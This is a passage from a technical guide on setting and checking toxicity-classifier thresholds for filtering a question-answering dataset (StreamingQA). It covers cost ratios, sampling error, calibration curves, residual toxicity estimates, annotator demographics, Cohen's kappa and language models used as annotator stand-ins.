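| 0.80 (keep both of the successive clean bands) | 184 | 216 | 213 |
| 0.75 (the StreamingQA rule) | 228 | 372 | 160 |

Reading past the lone clean band raised the net gain from 187 to 213. Deleting band 5 as well then lowered it to 160, which is less than the crudest rule achieved. The loss could be smaller with other invented numbers, but with the bar at 30%, deleting a band whose true toxic share is below that always lowers the net gain.

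A margin of safety protects against a sample that underestimates the toxic share, but a sample can just as easily overestimate it, and the rule doesn't account for that. In practice, StreamingQA was stricter than its stated standard. Deleting a band that is 22% toxic, like band 5, makes sense only if keeping a toxic question is at least 3.5 times as bad as losing a harmless one.

#### Measuring the two costs

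Elkan warns that people often measure the two costs from different starting points. In a well-known German loan dataset, the bank's cost is 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted, even though the bank has the same cash after either refusal.

Deleting a toxic question can also remove a useful test. For example, a needlessly gory question about a murder may test whether a model knows who committed it. Suppose every question has the same usefulness *u*, toxic or not, and a toxic one also does harm *h*. Deleting a band is then worthwhile when *qh* > *u*, so the bar is *u*/*h*. A 30% bar now means that a toxic question does 3.3 times as much harm as a question does good. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 2.3, because *d* is the harm left after subtracting the question's usefulness.

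Liška and colleagues used 30% for all six categories, which also assumes the same ratio in each between the harm of losing a harmless question and the harm of keeping a harmful one. That assumption is debatable for identity attack. A harmless question with a high identity attack score probably mentions a social group, so losing it may do more damage than losing a harmless question about a football player. If it is twice as bad and *d* stays the same, the bar should be 46%. But a real identity attack may also be worse than a swear word. If both mistakes are twice as bad, the bar goes back to 30%. A builder who settles these ratios first can derive a separate bar for each category.

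#### Why the bar is not a score

Toxicity scores aren't true probabilities, so a builder can't simply set the threshold at 0.30. In StreamingQA, the toxic share dropped below 30% at a score of about 0.60 for severe toxicity and about 0.95 for threat, with the other categories in between.

Elkan describes the same problem with naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat each feature of a text or other item as independent evidence. They tend to rank items correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. Elkan advises using data to find which score corresponds to the desired probability, which can be done by reading texts from each score band.

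This advice has some experimental support. In *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, Sheng and Ling compared two ways of setting a threshold on twelve standard datasets. One applied the cost formula directly to the classifier's probabilities. The other searched labelled examples for the threshold with the lowest total cost, and it did clearly better on nine datasets and equally well on one. The datasets covered subjects such as medical diagnosis, credit and board games, but none consisted of text, so the result is suggestive at best for toxicity.

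### What the filter removed

The six thresholds together removed about 0.57% of the questions. Liška and colleagues give the percentage removed from each part of the dataset, and the number of deleted questions can be calculated from the number that remained.

| Part of the dataset | Share removed | Questions remaining | Questions removed (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 0.60% | 99,402 | about 600 |
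| Validation | 0.61% | 9,939 | about 61 |
| Evaluation, generated | 0.43% | 27,620 | about 119 |
| Evaluation, written by people | 0.65% | 8,758 | about 57 |
| All | 0.57% | 145,719 | about 840 |

In the evaluation set, filtering removed a larger share of the human-written questions than of the generated ones. This difference does not establish that people write more toxic questions than a language model does, because a language model also generated the training questions, and filtering removed 0.60% of those. The dates of the questions may matter more than who wrote them, since the training questions are set in 2007 to 2019 and the evaluation questions in 2020. These figures are also deletion rates, and nobody has published how many of the deleted questions were toxic.

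Liška and colleagues report more than 5,500 annotated examples, which is a lot compared with what the filter deleted. The rule requires annotating only 36 bands across the six categories, or 1,800 questions. They don't explain the difference. Some of it may come from the early comparison with the general toxicity score, or they may have counted the two annotators' judgments separately.

Either way, they annotated several times as many examples as the 840 questions they deleted. They could have read every question above the thresholds and deleted only the toxic ones, which would have kept the harmless questions in those bands. That plan seems better for a dataset of this size, with annotators using the bands only to decide how far down to read. It wouldn't work for a web collection with millions of flagged pages.

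Liška and colleagues state in the release notes that the public files contain only the questions left after filtering. Outsiders can use the released scores to reread the bands just below each threshold and set a stricter threshold, but they can't check what the filter deleted.

### What the paper leaves out

The paper doesn't explain how the team settled disagreements between the two annotators, though the method can change a threshold. Suppose each annotator judges 15 of the 50 questions in a band toxic, but they agree on only 10 of them. The toxic share is 40% if a question counts as toxic when either annotator says so, and 20% if both must say so. The annotators would keep reading under the first rule, but under the second the band would count as clean and the search might end.

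The toxic shares of the individual bands are also missing, though they would have fit in a table of about 36 numbers. With them, a builder who preferred a bar of 20% or 50% could see where the thresholds would have fallen. The builder could also see whether the toxic share dropped steeply near each threshold, in which case the exact bar hardly matters, or so gradually that a bar of 25% would have deleted several more bands.

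Liška and colleagues also don't say why they chose 30%, or whether they chose it before the annotators started. A team that picks the percentage after seeing the results can choose one that gives the thresholds it expected. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but a reader can't rule it out.

Xin documented a similar procedure much more fully. Before anyone saw a label, Xin decided to use the lowest of five similarity thresholds that reached 90% precision, counting doubtful cases as mistakes. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of problems without seeing the similarity scores or each other's answers. They agreed on 531 pairs (89.4%), and a third review settled the other 63. None of the thresholds reached 90% precision on the calibration data, and Xin reported this failure instead of lowering the precision requirement.

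Hiding the scores from annotators would be useful for toxicity as well. People who know they are reading the top band may expect toxic questions and so label more questions as toxic. Liška and colleagues don't mention whether their annotators knew which band they were reading. A builder can hide the bands by shuffling together the samples from four or five of them before annotation. The annotators may then read a few more bands than the stopping rule requires, at 50 questions each.

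## How many texts to annotate, and what the filter misses

StreamingQA's annotators judged each band by a sample of 50 questions, and another 50 from the same band would have given a somewhat different toxic share. If the sample is random and the band is much larger than 50, the number of toxic questions in the sample follows a binomial distribution. For a band with a true toxic share of *q*, the chance of finding exactly *x* toxic questions among *n* is

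P(*x*) = C(*n*, *x*) × *q*^*x* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *x*),

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to pick *x* questions out of *n*.

Suppose the annotators find 15 toxic questions among 50, or 30%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true share for at least 95% of samples.) So the band could have few enough toxic questions that the builder would keep it, or it could be nearly half toxic.

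### How often a sample misleads

A band looks clean if at most 14 of its 50 sampled questions are toxic. The table shows the chance of this for several true shares of toxic questions, and for larger samples with the same 30% threshold.

| True toxic share | Looks clean with 50 texts | Two such bands in a row, 50 texts each | Looks clean with 100 texts | Looks clean with 200 texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
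| 40% | 5% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 35% | 19% | 3.5% | 12% | 6% |
| 30% | 45% | 20% | 46% | 47% |
| 25% | 75% | 56% | 85% | 94% |
| 20% | 94% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Requiring two clean bands in a row protects well against stopping while the bands are still 40% toxic, but less well when the toxic share falls slowly. If four successive bands are all 35% toxic, there is about a 9% chance that at least one neighbouring pair looks clean.

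The rule makes the opposite mistake, continuing for too long, much more often. If two successive bands are both 25% toxic, the annotators should stop there, but 44% of the time at least one of the bands looks too toxic and they continue. The filter then deletes at least one more band than it should. Chance therefore tends to make the filter too strict, in addition to the extra band that the rule deletes anyway.

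Larger samples help with bands that are clearly on one side of the bar. They barely help with a band at exactly 30%, but a mistake there is harmless, because keeping the band is no better or worse than deleting it. With an observed share of 30%, 100 texts narrow the interval to 21–40%, and 200 texts to 24–37%. Halving the width takes about four times as many texts.

Sampling 100 questions from each of StreamingQA's 36 bands would have meant annotating 3,600, and sampling 200 would have meant 7,200. Liška and colleagues annotated about 5,500 examples, which would have been enough for about 150 per band. Annotators could read fewer texts by starting with 50 per band and reading another 100 only when the toxic share is between about 20% and 40%. Most of the highest bands would not need a second sample.

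### More texts or more annotators

If two annotators each read 50 questions, giving them different questions usually produces a better estimate of the toxic share than giving them the same ones, because a second opinion on one question adds less information than an opinion on a new one.

Research on comparing AI systems by human ratings is more divided. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that single ratings of a set of documents gave more stable results than double ratings of half as many. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the better choice depended on the measure used to compare the systems. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item on a toxicity dataset was 9 under one model of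 rater behavior and 20 under another. These studies compare two systems, which is a different problem from estimating one percentage, so they don't settle how many ratings each text in a score band needs.

Annotators need to label some of the same questions so the builder can check whether they agree. One compromise is to give each annotator mostly different questions, plus a shared batch in each category.

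### Calibration curves

Judging each band separately wastes information, because the bands above and below it also say something about how toxic it is. A calibration curve uses all the judgments together. It gives the toxic share that annotators observe at each score, and the builder can set the threshold where the curve crosses the bar. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, describe several ways to fit one, including these three:

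- **Binning** divides the scores into ranges and uses the observed toxic share in each. StreamingQA's procedure is a form of binning.
- **Isotonic regression** adds the condition that the toxic share can't fall as the score rises. Where neighbouring bins break this condition, the method averages them.
- **Platt scaling** fits a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + *e*^−(*as* + *b*)), where *s* is the score and the data determine *a* and *b*.

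The invented example from the previous section, with 50 annotated questions in each of six bands, shows how much the choice can matter.

| Scores | Binning | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95–1.00 | 82% | 82% | 73% |
| 0.90–0.95 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.85–0.90 | 26% | 32% | 45% |
| 0.80–0.85 | 38% | 32% | 31% |
| 0.75–0.80 | 22% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.70–0.75 | 14% | 14% | 12% |

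Isotonic regression averages the single clean band with the dirty band below it, which puts both at 32% and the threshold at 0.80. The Platt curve (*a* = 12.0, *b* = −10.7) crosses 30% at a score of about 0.82. StreamingQA's rule gave 0.75, mostly because it deliberately deletes one clean band.

The Platt curve also estimates that 45% of the texts scoring from 0.85 to 0.90 are harmful, but the annotators found only 26%. A gap that wide would be unusual by chance. It could mean that the true curve isn't S-shaped, or that the band contains a cluster of harmless questions. A builder who looked only at the threshold on the smooth curve would miss such a cluster, but a plot of the observed shares next to the fitted ones would show the gap.

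Isotonic regression also has the practical drawback of giving many texts the same value. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), which tested models that label images as safe or unsafe, reports a case where the threshold could flag up to 5% of the harmless training items. It flagged only 2.5%, because the next lower threshold would have added a large group of tied items at once.

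### Where to read more

Nothing requires a builder to read the same number of texts from every band. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a fixed amount of reading so as to estimate the overall toxic share as precisely as possible. Each band gets a number of texts proportional to

*N* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *N* is the number of texts in the band and *q* its toxic share. Large bands get more because an error in them affects more texts. Bands near 50% toxic get more because their samples vary the most. The builder doesn't know *q* in advance, so a small pilot sample from each band has to supply a first guess.

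In the invented example, Neyman allocation would assign about 84 of the 300 judgments to the lowest band and only about 15 to the highest. This works well for estimating the number of toxic questions, but less well for setting a threshold, because the useful judgments for that come from the bands nearest the threshold. A builder who wants to do both could annotate about 20 texts from every band, then decide how to divide the remaining judgments.

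Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, measured how much reading this can save. They used Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments that human annotators had already labelled for toxicity, and built a crude filter from ten keywords. About 5.9% of the 1.7 million comments were toxic. The filter had a precision of 58% and a recall of 33%, and 4.1% of the comments it did not flag were toxic. Its accuracy, the share of all comments it classified correctly, was still nearly 95% because most comments are not toxic.

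The researchers then asked how many of the remaining comments someone would have to label to estimate that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value.

| Method | Labels needed |
| --- | --- |
| Random sample | 2,247 |
| Eight score bins from a simple word-based classifier | about 1,240 |
| Eight score bins from RoBERTa, a small language model | about 940 |
| Ideal bins and allocation, which require knowing the answers already | 353 |

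The practical methods used 50 pilot labels per bin. Bins with equal numbers of comments did better than equal-width bins, the kind StreamingQA used. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people supply all the labels used to calculate it.

The savings were smaller on Reddit, ranging from 15% to 42% across six forums. Wei and colleagues had trained the classifier on comments from a different forum, so a dataset builder using an off-the-shelf classifier should probably expect savings closer to these.

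### Carrying a threshold to another corpus

Reusing a threshold that somebody else has set saves the work of annotating bands. Wu and Resnick tested how well Perspective API's scores carry over between platforms. They collected comments on the same news stories from Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, and oversampled those with rare scores. Online workers labelled 1,144 comments from Reddit, 1,154 from Twitter/X and 1,162 from YouTube. Five workers labelled each comment, and a majority vote decided its label.

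All three calibration curves lay entirely below the line where the score equals the toxic share. For example, fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 were toxic. The curves also differed by platform, and at a score of 0.5, a YouTube comment was more likely to be toxic than one from Reddit or Twitter/X, even though the news stories were the same on all three platforms. When Jigsaw changed the classifier in May 2022, many scores dropped and all three curves moved up.

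A builder who reuses an old threshold on a new corpus assumes that the calibration curve is the same in both. Wu and Resnick compare this with the assumption behind the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, that only the proportion of toxic texts differs between the two. Under that second assumption, the curve has to change. Suppose 3% of the old corpus is toxic, and 30% of its texts scoring 0.80 are toxic. If only 1% of the new corpus is toxic, about 12% of its texts scoring 0.80 would be toxic, and the old threshold would delete far too much.

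Wu and Resnick think a stable curve is the more plausible assumption for toxicity, because readers react to the words in front of them, whatever the rest of the collection contains. Their estimates based on that assumption also stayed fairly steady through the change in May 2022. But they point out that the curve can shift even if readers' judgments stay the same, because different kinds of text can share a score. Texts that score 0.80 may be mostly insults in a political forum but mostly harmless talk about shooting and balls in sports news.

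Studies in other fields found similar results. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance* set thresholds to flag 5% of the harmless items in one image benchmark. Those thresholds flagged 5% to 6% of new harmless items from the same benchmark, but 17% to 20% of those from another. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) applied one text classifier at three hospitals. The raw scores didn't fully match the observed rates at any hospital, and fitting a separate isotonic curve for each one improved the match at all three.

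A threshold can't safely be reused on another corpus without new labels, but it can reduce how many are needed. A dataset builder could label 100 texts from just above the borrowed threshold and 100 from just below it. If the share of harmful texts is clearly above the acceptable level in the upper sample and clearly below it in the lower one, the threshold is probably about right. Otherwise the builder has to label more bands, higher or lower depending on the results.

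### What StreamingQA's filter missed

A builder can use band samples to choose the threshold, but needs a sample of the texts that remain after filtering to measure residual toxicity, the fraction of those texts that are still toxic.

Liška and colleagues checked 1,000 questions after filtering and "estimated that 0.5% of toxic questions remain". This probably means that 5 of the 1,000 sampled questions were toxic, rather than that the filter caught 99.5% of the toxic questions. The filter removed only about 840 questions, so if it had caught 99.5% of the toxic ones, at most four or five would be left among 145,719, and a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none of them.

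On that reading, about 730 toxic questions remain in the dataset. Five is a small number to build on, and the 95% interval for the true share runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, or roughly 240 to 1,700 questions. Recall follows from the number removed:

recall ≤ 840 / (840 + 730) ≈ 53%.

This is an upper limit because it counts all 840 deleted questions as toxic. Given the interval for the remaining questions, the limit could be anywhere from 33% to 78%. If only half of the deleted questions were toxic, the central estimate of recall would fall to about 37%.

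By the same figures, at most about 1.1% of the questions were toxic before filtering and about 0.5% were afterwards. The filter may have halved the toxic share, which is useful, but it didn't come close to removing all the toxic questions. The thresholds weren't necessarily too high, though. If many of the missed questions are politely worded but doubtful claims, which Perspective API can't recognise, lower thresholds would mostly delete harmless questions. Liška and colleagues don't describe the five toxic questions or give their scores, so it's hard to know whether this is the case.

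Estimating the figure precisely would take a much larger sample. Wei and colleagues' formula gives about 19,000 randomly chosen questions for estimating a share of 0.5% to within a fifth of its value. About 8,000 would be enough if score bins reduced the sample size as much as they did on Civil Comments. Anyone could do this check, because the scores are public.

### How others check what is left

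*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), which describes a collection of web text in almost 200 languages, reports a similar check and includes the uncertainty. Native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 random documents per language, 348 on average. They marked pornography, leftover page clutter, unnatural text and documents in the wrong language. The 95% interval for pornography was 0–2% in English and 2–7% in Norwegian Bokmål. These intervals show readers that the English rate is low and that neither estimate is exact.

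However, the intervals account only for sampling error, not disagreement between annotators. One Czech annotator marked 34% of the documents as unnatural and another marked 1%, both outside the published interval of 24–30% for Czech. Toxicity is also a matter of judgment, so the binomial interval for StreamingQA probably understates the true uncertainty too.

Lawyers have more experience with this problem than dataset builders do. In a lawsuit, each side may have to find the relevant documents among millions, and software discards most of the others. Any relevant documents the software misses are in the discarded pile, just as the toxic texts a filter misses are in the dataset the builder keeps. Lawyers check for these missed documents with an elusion test. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, defines this as reading a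 random sample of the documents that nobody plans to hand over or review.

The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* recommends sampling 400 documents from the set that search terms select and 6,000 from the set they discard. The second sample is much larger because relevant documents are rare in the discarded set. If Liška and colleagues had read 6,000 of the remaining questions and again found that 0.5% were toxic, the upper limit on recall would have been between about 45% and 63%, instead of between 33% and 78%.

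Another ACEDS article warns that sampling only the discarded pile can overestimate recall, and advises sampling the reviewed documents as well. StreamingQA's figures likewise don't cover the deleted questions. The Future Society/IEEE also advise considering how important the missed documents are. For a toxicity filter, that would mean reporting whether the toxic questions that remain contain mild swearing or an attack on a minority.

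Judges have accepted elusion tests without agreeing on a passing score. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites several American cases, including one against Uber in 2024 in which the court ordered disclosure of recall but declined to set a required percentage.

### When to read every flagged text

The 840 deleted questions came from 30 bands across the six categories, an average of 28 per band if each question scored high in only one category. Many questions probably scored high in two or more, which raises the average, but the highest bands are usually the smallest. Many bands therefore probably held fewer than 50 questions, unless the annotators sampled from a larger pool, such as the questions before quality filtering.

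In a band with fewer than 50 questions, the annotators would have read every one. There would be no sampling error, so the binomial interval would not apply. The annotators would also have known which questions were harmless, so deleting the whole band would discard judgments they had already made.

Whether to read every text in a larger band depends on the cost of reading. As before, let *c* be the loss from deleting a harmless text and *d* the loss from keeping a toxic one, and let *r* be the cost of reading one text. In a band above the bar, the alternative to reading is to delete everything, so reading avoids an average loss of (1 − *q*)*c* per text. In a band below the bar, the alternative is to keep everything, so reading avoids an average loss of *qd* per text. Reading is worthwhile when *r* is less than the smaller of (1 − *q*)*c* and *qd*, assuming the annotators judge correctly.

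With a bar of 30%, *c* = 1 and *d* = 2.33, the saving per text is as follows.

| Toxic share of the band | What reading one text saves |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.12 |
| 0.5% | 0.01 |

Reading texts helps most at the toxicity threshold, where the mistakes from deleting or keeping a whole band do the most harm. If reading a text is a tenth as bad as losing a harmless one, it is worth reading every text in bands that are about 4% to 90% toxic. Above that range it is better to delete the whole band, and below it to keep everything.

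Reading flagged texts often takes less time than people expect. Wei and colleagues hired an annotator who labelled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. At that speed, two people could each have read all 840 of StreamingQA's deleted questions in under an hour and a half, though checking the answers against the articles would take longer. But reading a million flagged web pages would take each annotator nearly 1,700 hours, even at the pace of short comments.

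Identity attack is a good category to start with. If losing a harmless question is twice as bad there as in other categories, reading has twice the benefit in every band above the threshold, and even a band that is 80% toxic may be worth reading in full.

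## Choosing annotators and allowing for cultural differences

Only a small group of people judged the toxicity of StreamingQA's questions. Liška and colleagues say they cannot claim that the group was perfectly representative or knew the cultural context from every point of view. They don't report how many annotators there were or where they lived. The people who wrote questions for the dataset were university-educated native English speakers in the US or the UK, but Liška and colleagues don't say whether the toxicity annotators had similar backgrounds.

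The choice of annotators matters because the bar is a fixed number and some annotators are stricter than others. With the bar at 30%, a builder would keep a band of 50 questions if one pool of annotators judged 12 of them toxic (24%), but remove the same band if a stricter pool judged 18 of them toxic (36%).

Stricter annotators can also end up reading further down the score bands before they stop. In the earlier invented example, the annotators found 11 toxic questions in the band from 0.75 to 0.80 and 7 in the band below it. A pool that marked 50% more questions as toxic would find about 16 and 10, so only the lower band would count as clean. If the next band down were clean too, the threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.70, and the filter would delete 900 questions instead of 600.

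To compare two pools of annotators, a builder has to give them the same texts. If each pool read its own sample of 50 from a band that was 30% toxic, the numbers they marked toxic would differ by six or more (12 against 18, for example) nearly a quarter of the time, even if both pools were equally strict.

### Who rates what as toxic

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and all five gave the same rating for only 15% of them.

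The team then estimated how much each rater trait changed the odds of a "toxic" rating (the share rated toxic divided by the share not rated toxic), holding the other traits constant. The last column below shows the result of applying each odds ratio to a score band where the comparison group would rate 25% of the text toxic.

| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio | Toxic share instead of 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
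| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 38% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 35% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 33% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 31% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 27% |
| Has witnessed toxic content online | Has not | 0.78 | 21% |

Four of these six differences would put the band above a 30% cutoff. The ratios are averages over all kinds of comments, so they may not hold within a particular band. The raters also decided for themselves what "toxic" means, whereas StreamingQA used written definitions, which probably narrowed such gaps. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly, so a pool balanced only by gender could still be unusually strict or lenient.

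The choice of annotators matters most for texts with middling scores. In a pilot with 800 comments, Kumar and colleagues found 90% agreement among raters on comments that Perspective API scored below 0.1 and 80% on those above 0.9, but only 65% between 0.5 and 0.6 and again between 0.7 and 0.8. StreamingQA's thresholds run from 0.55 to 0.90, so several of them lie where people disagree a lot. (The pilot used the general toxicity score, so the match is only approximate.)

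People disagree even more about what kind of harm a comment does. When all five raters in the survey considered a comment toxic, they chose exactly the same categories only 0.4% of the time. A builder who sets a separate threshold for each category therefore needs annotators who distinguish insults from identity attacks in about the same way.

#### Beliefs and identity

An annotator's beliefs can matter more than the annotator's race. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and filled in questionnaires about their attitudes. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts much less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Black and white annotators differed little, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

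In a further study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. In the earlier, larger group, Black and white annotators had not differed significantly on such posts. Both studies took place only in the US, and the earlier one used only 15 hand-picked posts, but they suggest that balancing a pool by race alone may not achieve much.

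These biases can cancel out in the share of posts labeled toxic. Suppose the only toxic posts in a sample of 50 are 15 anti-Black ones, and 10 of the harmless posts are in African American English. An annotator who misses five of the anti-Black posts and objects to five of those 10 harmless ones will still report the correct share, 30%, despite mislabeling ten posts. A builder who checked only the share would miss these errors, and one who used the labels to delete individual posts would keep five anti-Black posts and delete five harmless ones.

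Research on raters who belong to the groups being discussed shows a similar pattern. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people in neither group. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 news-site comments, two-thirds of which mentioned one of the two groups.

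The pools' ratings were close on average. If the control pool labelled 30% of comments as identity attacks, the odds ratios imply that the African American pool would label about 31% and the LGBTQ pool about 32%. The gap was wider for threats, where 30% in the control pool corresponds to about 38% in the African American pool and 34% in the LGBTQ pool. But for about 12% of the comments, each specialised pool's average rating was at least one point higher or lower than the control pool's on a four-point scale.

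The study may understate the differences. Applicants had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly, and they saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong. This was sensible quality control, but it probably excluded some people with unusual views and taught the rest a common standard.

### The same posts in five countries

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 English posts as hate or not. Five people in each country labelled each post, and their majority vote became that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

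Some of the disagreement between countries is ordinary disagreement between people, because any two panels of five will disagree about some posts. When the team ignored nationality and put annotators into random panels, pairs of panels agreed about 81% of the time, compared with an average of 78.8% for pairs of countries. Nationality therefore added only about two percentage points of disagreement on average, but seven between Singapore and South Africa. Some of the gap could also come from recruitment, since the team used a different crowdsourcing platform in Singapore.

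Two of the researchers examined 400 of the disputed posts. They attributed the disagreement most often to sarcasm, and next most often to annotators' personal views on divisive subjects. Sarcasm should be less of a problem in factual questions about the news, but those questions often involve divisive subjects.

Local annotators often understand a text better, but they can also share a local prejudice. One post complained that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude. Most annotators in Australia and in Britain labelled it hate, but most in Singapore did not. Perhaps Singaporeans recognised the post as ordinary grumbling. But Malays are a minority in Singapore, so the non-Malay annotators may have been used to hearing such remarks. Lee and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups within Singapore, so we can't tell from the country labels which explanation is right.

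Annotators also need a way to say they don't understand a message. Someone who doesn't know a slur will probably mark it as harmless if the only choices are "toxic" and "not toxic". *D3CODE* (2024), which compares judgments of offensiveness across cultures, gave annotators the option "I don't understand this message". Men and people aged 50 or under were generally less likely to choose it. They may have understood more or been more willing to guess.

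Recruiting annotators across cultures takes some effort. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) describes a study with 4,309 participants from eight regions. Its recruiters aimed for at least 100 people per country but fell short in South Korea and Qatar. The paper also warns that most annotation platforms draw on a limited range of cultures, so a dataset builder who requests "English-speaking annotators" may get a fairly narrow group.

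### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators can agree often just because most texts are harmless. If both mark nearly everything as harmless, they will agree on nearly everything, even if they never pick out the same toxic text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing their agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of texts they agree on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would agree on if each kept the same rate of toxic labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

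Here are two invented bands of 50 questions, each read by the same two annotators.

| | Band near the bar | Mostly harmless band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say toxic | 10 | 1 |
| Only annotator A says toxic | 5 | 2 |
| Only annotator B says toxic | 5 | 2 |
| Both say harmless | 30 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.29 |

In the band near the bar, the two annotators agree on 80% of the questions, and each calls 30% toxic. By chance, both would say "toxic" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the questions and "harmless" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they would agree on 58%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate, although 80% agreement sounds high. In the mostly harmless band, raw agreement rises to 92% but kappa falls to 0.29, because the annotators agree on only one of the five questions that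 either of them marked toxic.

Kappa values in real annotation work are often moderate too. Two of the Korean team's researchers classified the reasons for disagreement in the 400 disputed posts, and their kappa was 0.556 before they discussed their differences. Liška and colleagues report no agreement figure for StreamingQA. A builder should publish the four counts as well as kappa, because kappa alone doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed about many questions or only about a few rare toxic ones.

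Kappa can't detect a blind spot that the annotators share. If neither of them knows that a phrase is a slur, both will mark it as harmless and their agreement will go up. The classifier may not catch the mistake either. For anti-Black posts, Sap and colleagues found that Perspective API's scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people with less racist beliefs (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. To find a shared blind spot, somebody outside the pool has to reread some of the questions the annotators agreed on.

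A low kappa may mean that the annotators were careless, that the definition was vague, or that two competent people understood the question differently. Kappa alone can't distinguish between these causes, but asking annotators to explain some of their disagreements is an easy way to find out.

### Language models as stand-ins for annotators

Since recruiting people from many groups is slow, a dataset builder might ask a language model to answer as a member of each group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models this way. They compared the models' ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy with those of real annotators, grouped by American categories of gender, age, race and education. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of white and college-educated annotators.

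Asking a model to rate as a member of a group often made its ratings less like that group's. When the team told instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests, as chatbots are) to judge offensiveness as a Black annotator, the similarity to real Black annotators' ratings fell by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts seem to have shifted the ratings too far. Black annotators rated the comments as more offensive than average by 0.052 on another scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated the comments about the same as everyone else, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

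The choice of model can also matter more than the profile. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had models label utterances while playing different experts. Agreement (kappa) was 0.68 to 0.90 when one model played different experts, but 0.48 to 0.64 when different models played the same expert. So a builder who runs one model under five profiles gets closer to one annotator than to five. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) profiled models on three content-moderation datasets and reports that they matched young men from Sub-Saharan Africa least and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania most.

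A group's average doesn't determine what any one member thinks, and assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) gave three small, older language models the demographics of individual annotators and had them predict those annotators' labels. The extra information made the predictions worse in five of six tests. It helped more often when the researchers first trained a model on real annotations, particularly for texts that people disagreed about. But a dataset builder with enough real annotations to train such a model has already recruited annotators.

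#### Evidence in favour of models

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking an easier question. They had models estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, using 120 comments that at least 50 members of each group had already judged. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average answer of three to five women. One person's answer can differ considerably from the group's overall opinion, while the model gave nearly the same estimate each time.

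Yet a steady estimate is less useful for setting a threshold, because the builder needs the average over a whole band rather than an accurate figure for each question. Individual differences tend to even out over a band, but a model that overestimates the group's toxic share by 8 points will still be 8 points too high over the entire band. Amin and colleagues make the same distinction in their error formula, where averaging more answers reduces random variation but not bias. Combining models from different companies reduced the error only modestly.

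The models also did worse on smaller and more narrowly defined groups. Human estimators beat most of the models at identifying comments that men and non-binary people would judge differently. Although the study otherwise favours models, this result is discouraging because builders most need outside help in these cases.

A builder could still save some work by having a language model screen every question in a band and pass the doubtful ones to people, or by using the model's estimates to decide which bands to read first. Amin and colleagues recommend regular checks by people, and they accept that in high-stakes decisions those affected may have a claim to be consulted, however accurate the model is.

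### Ways of combining judgments

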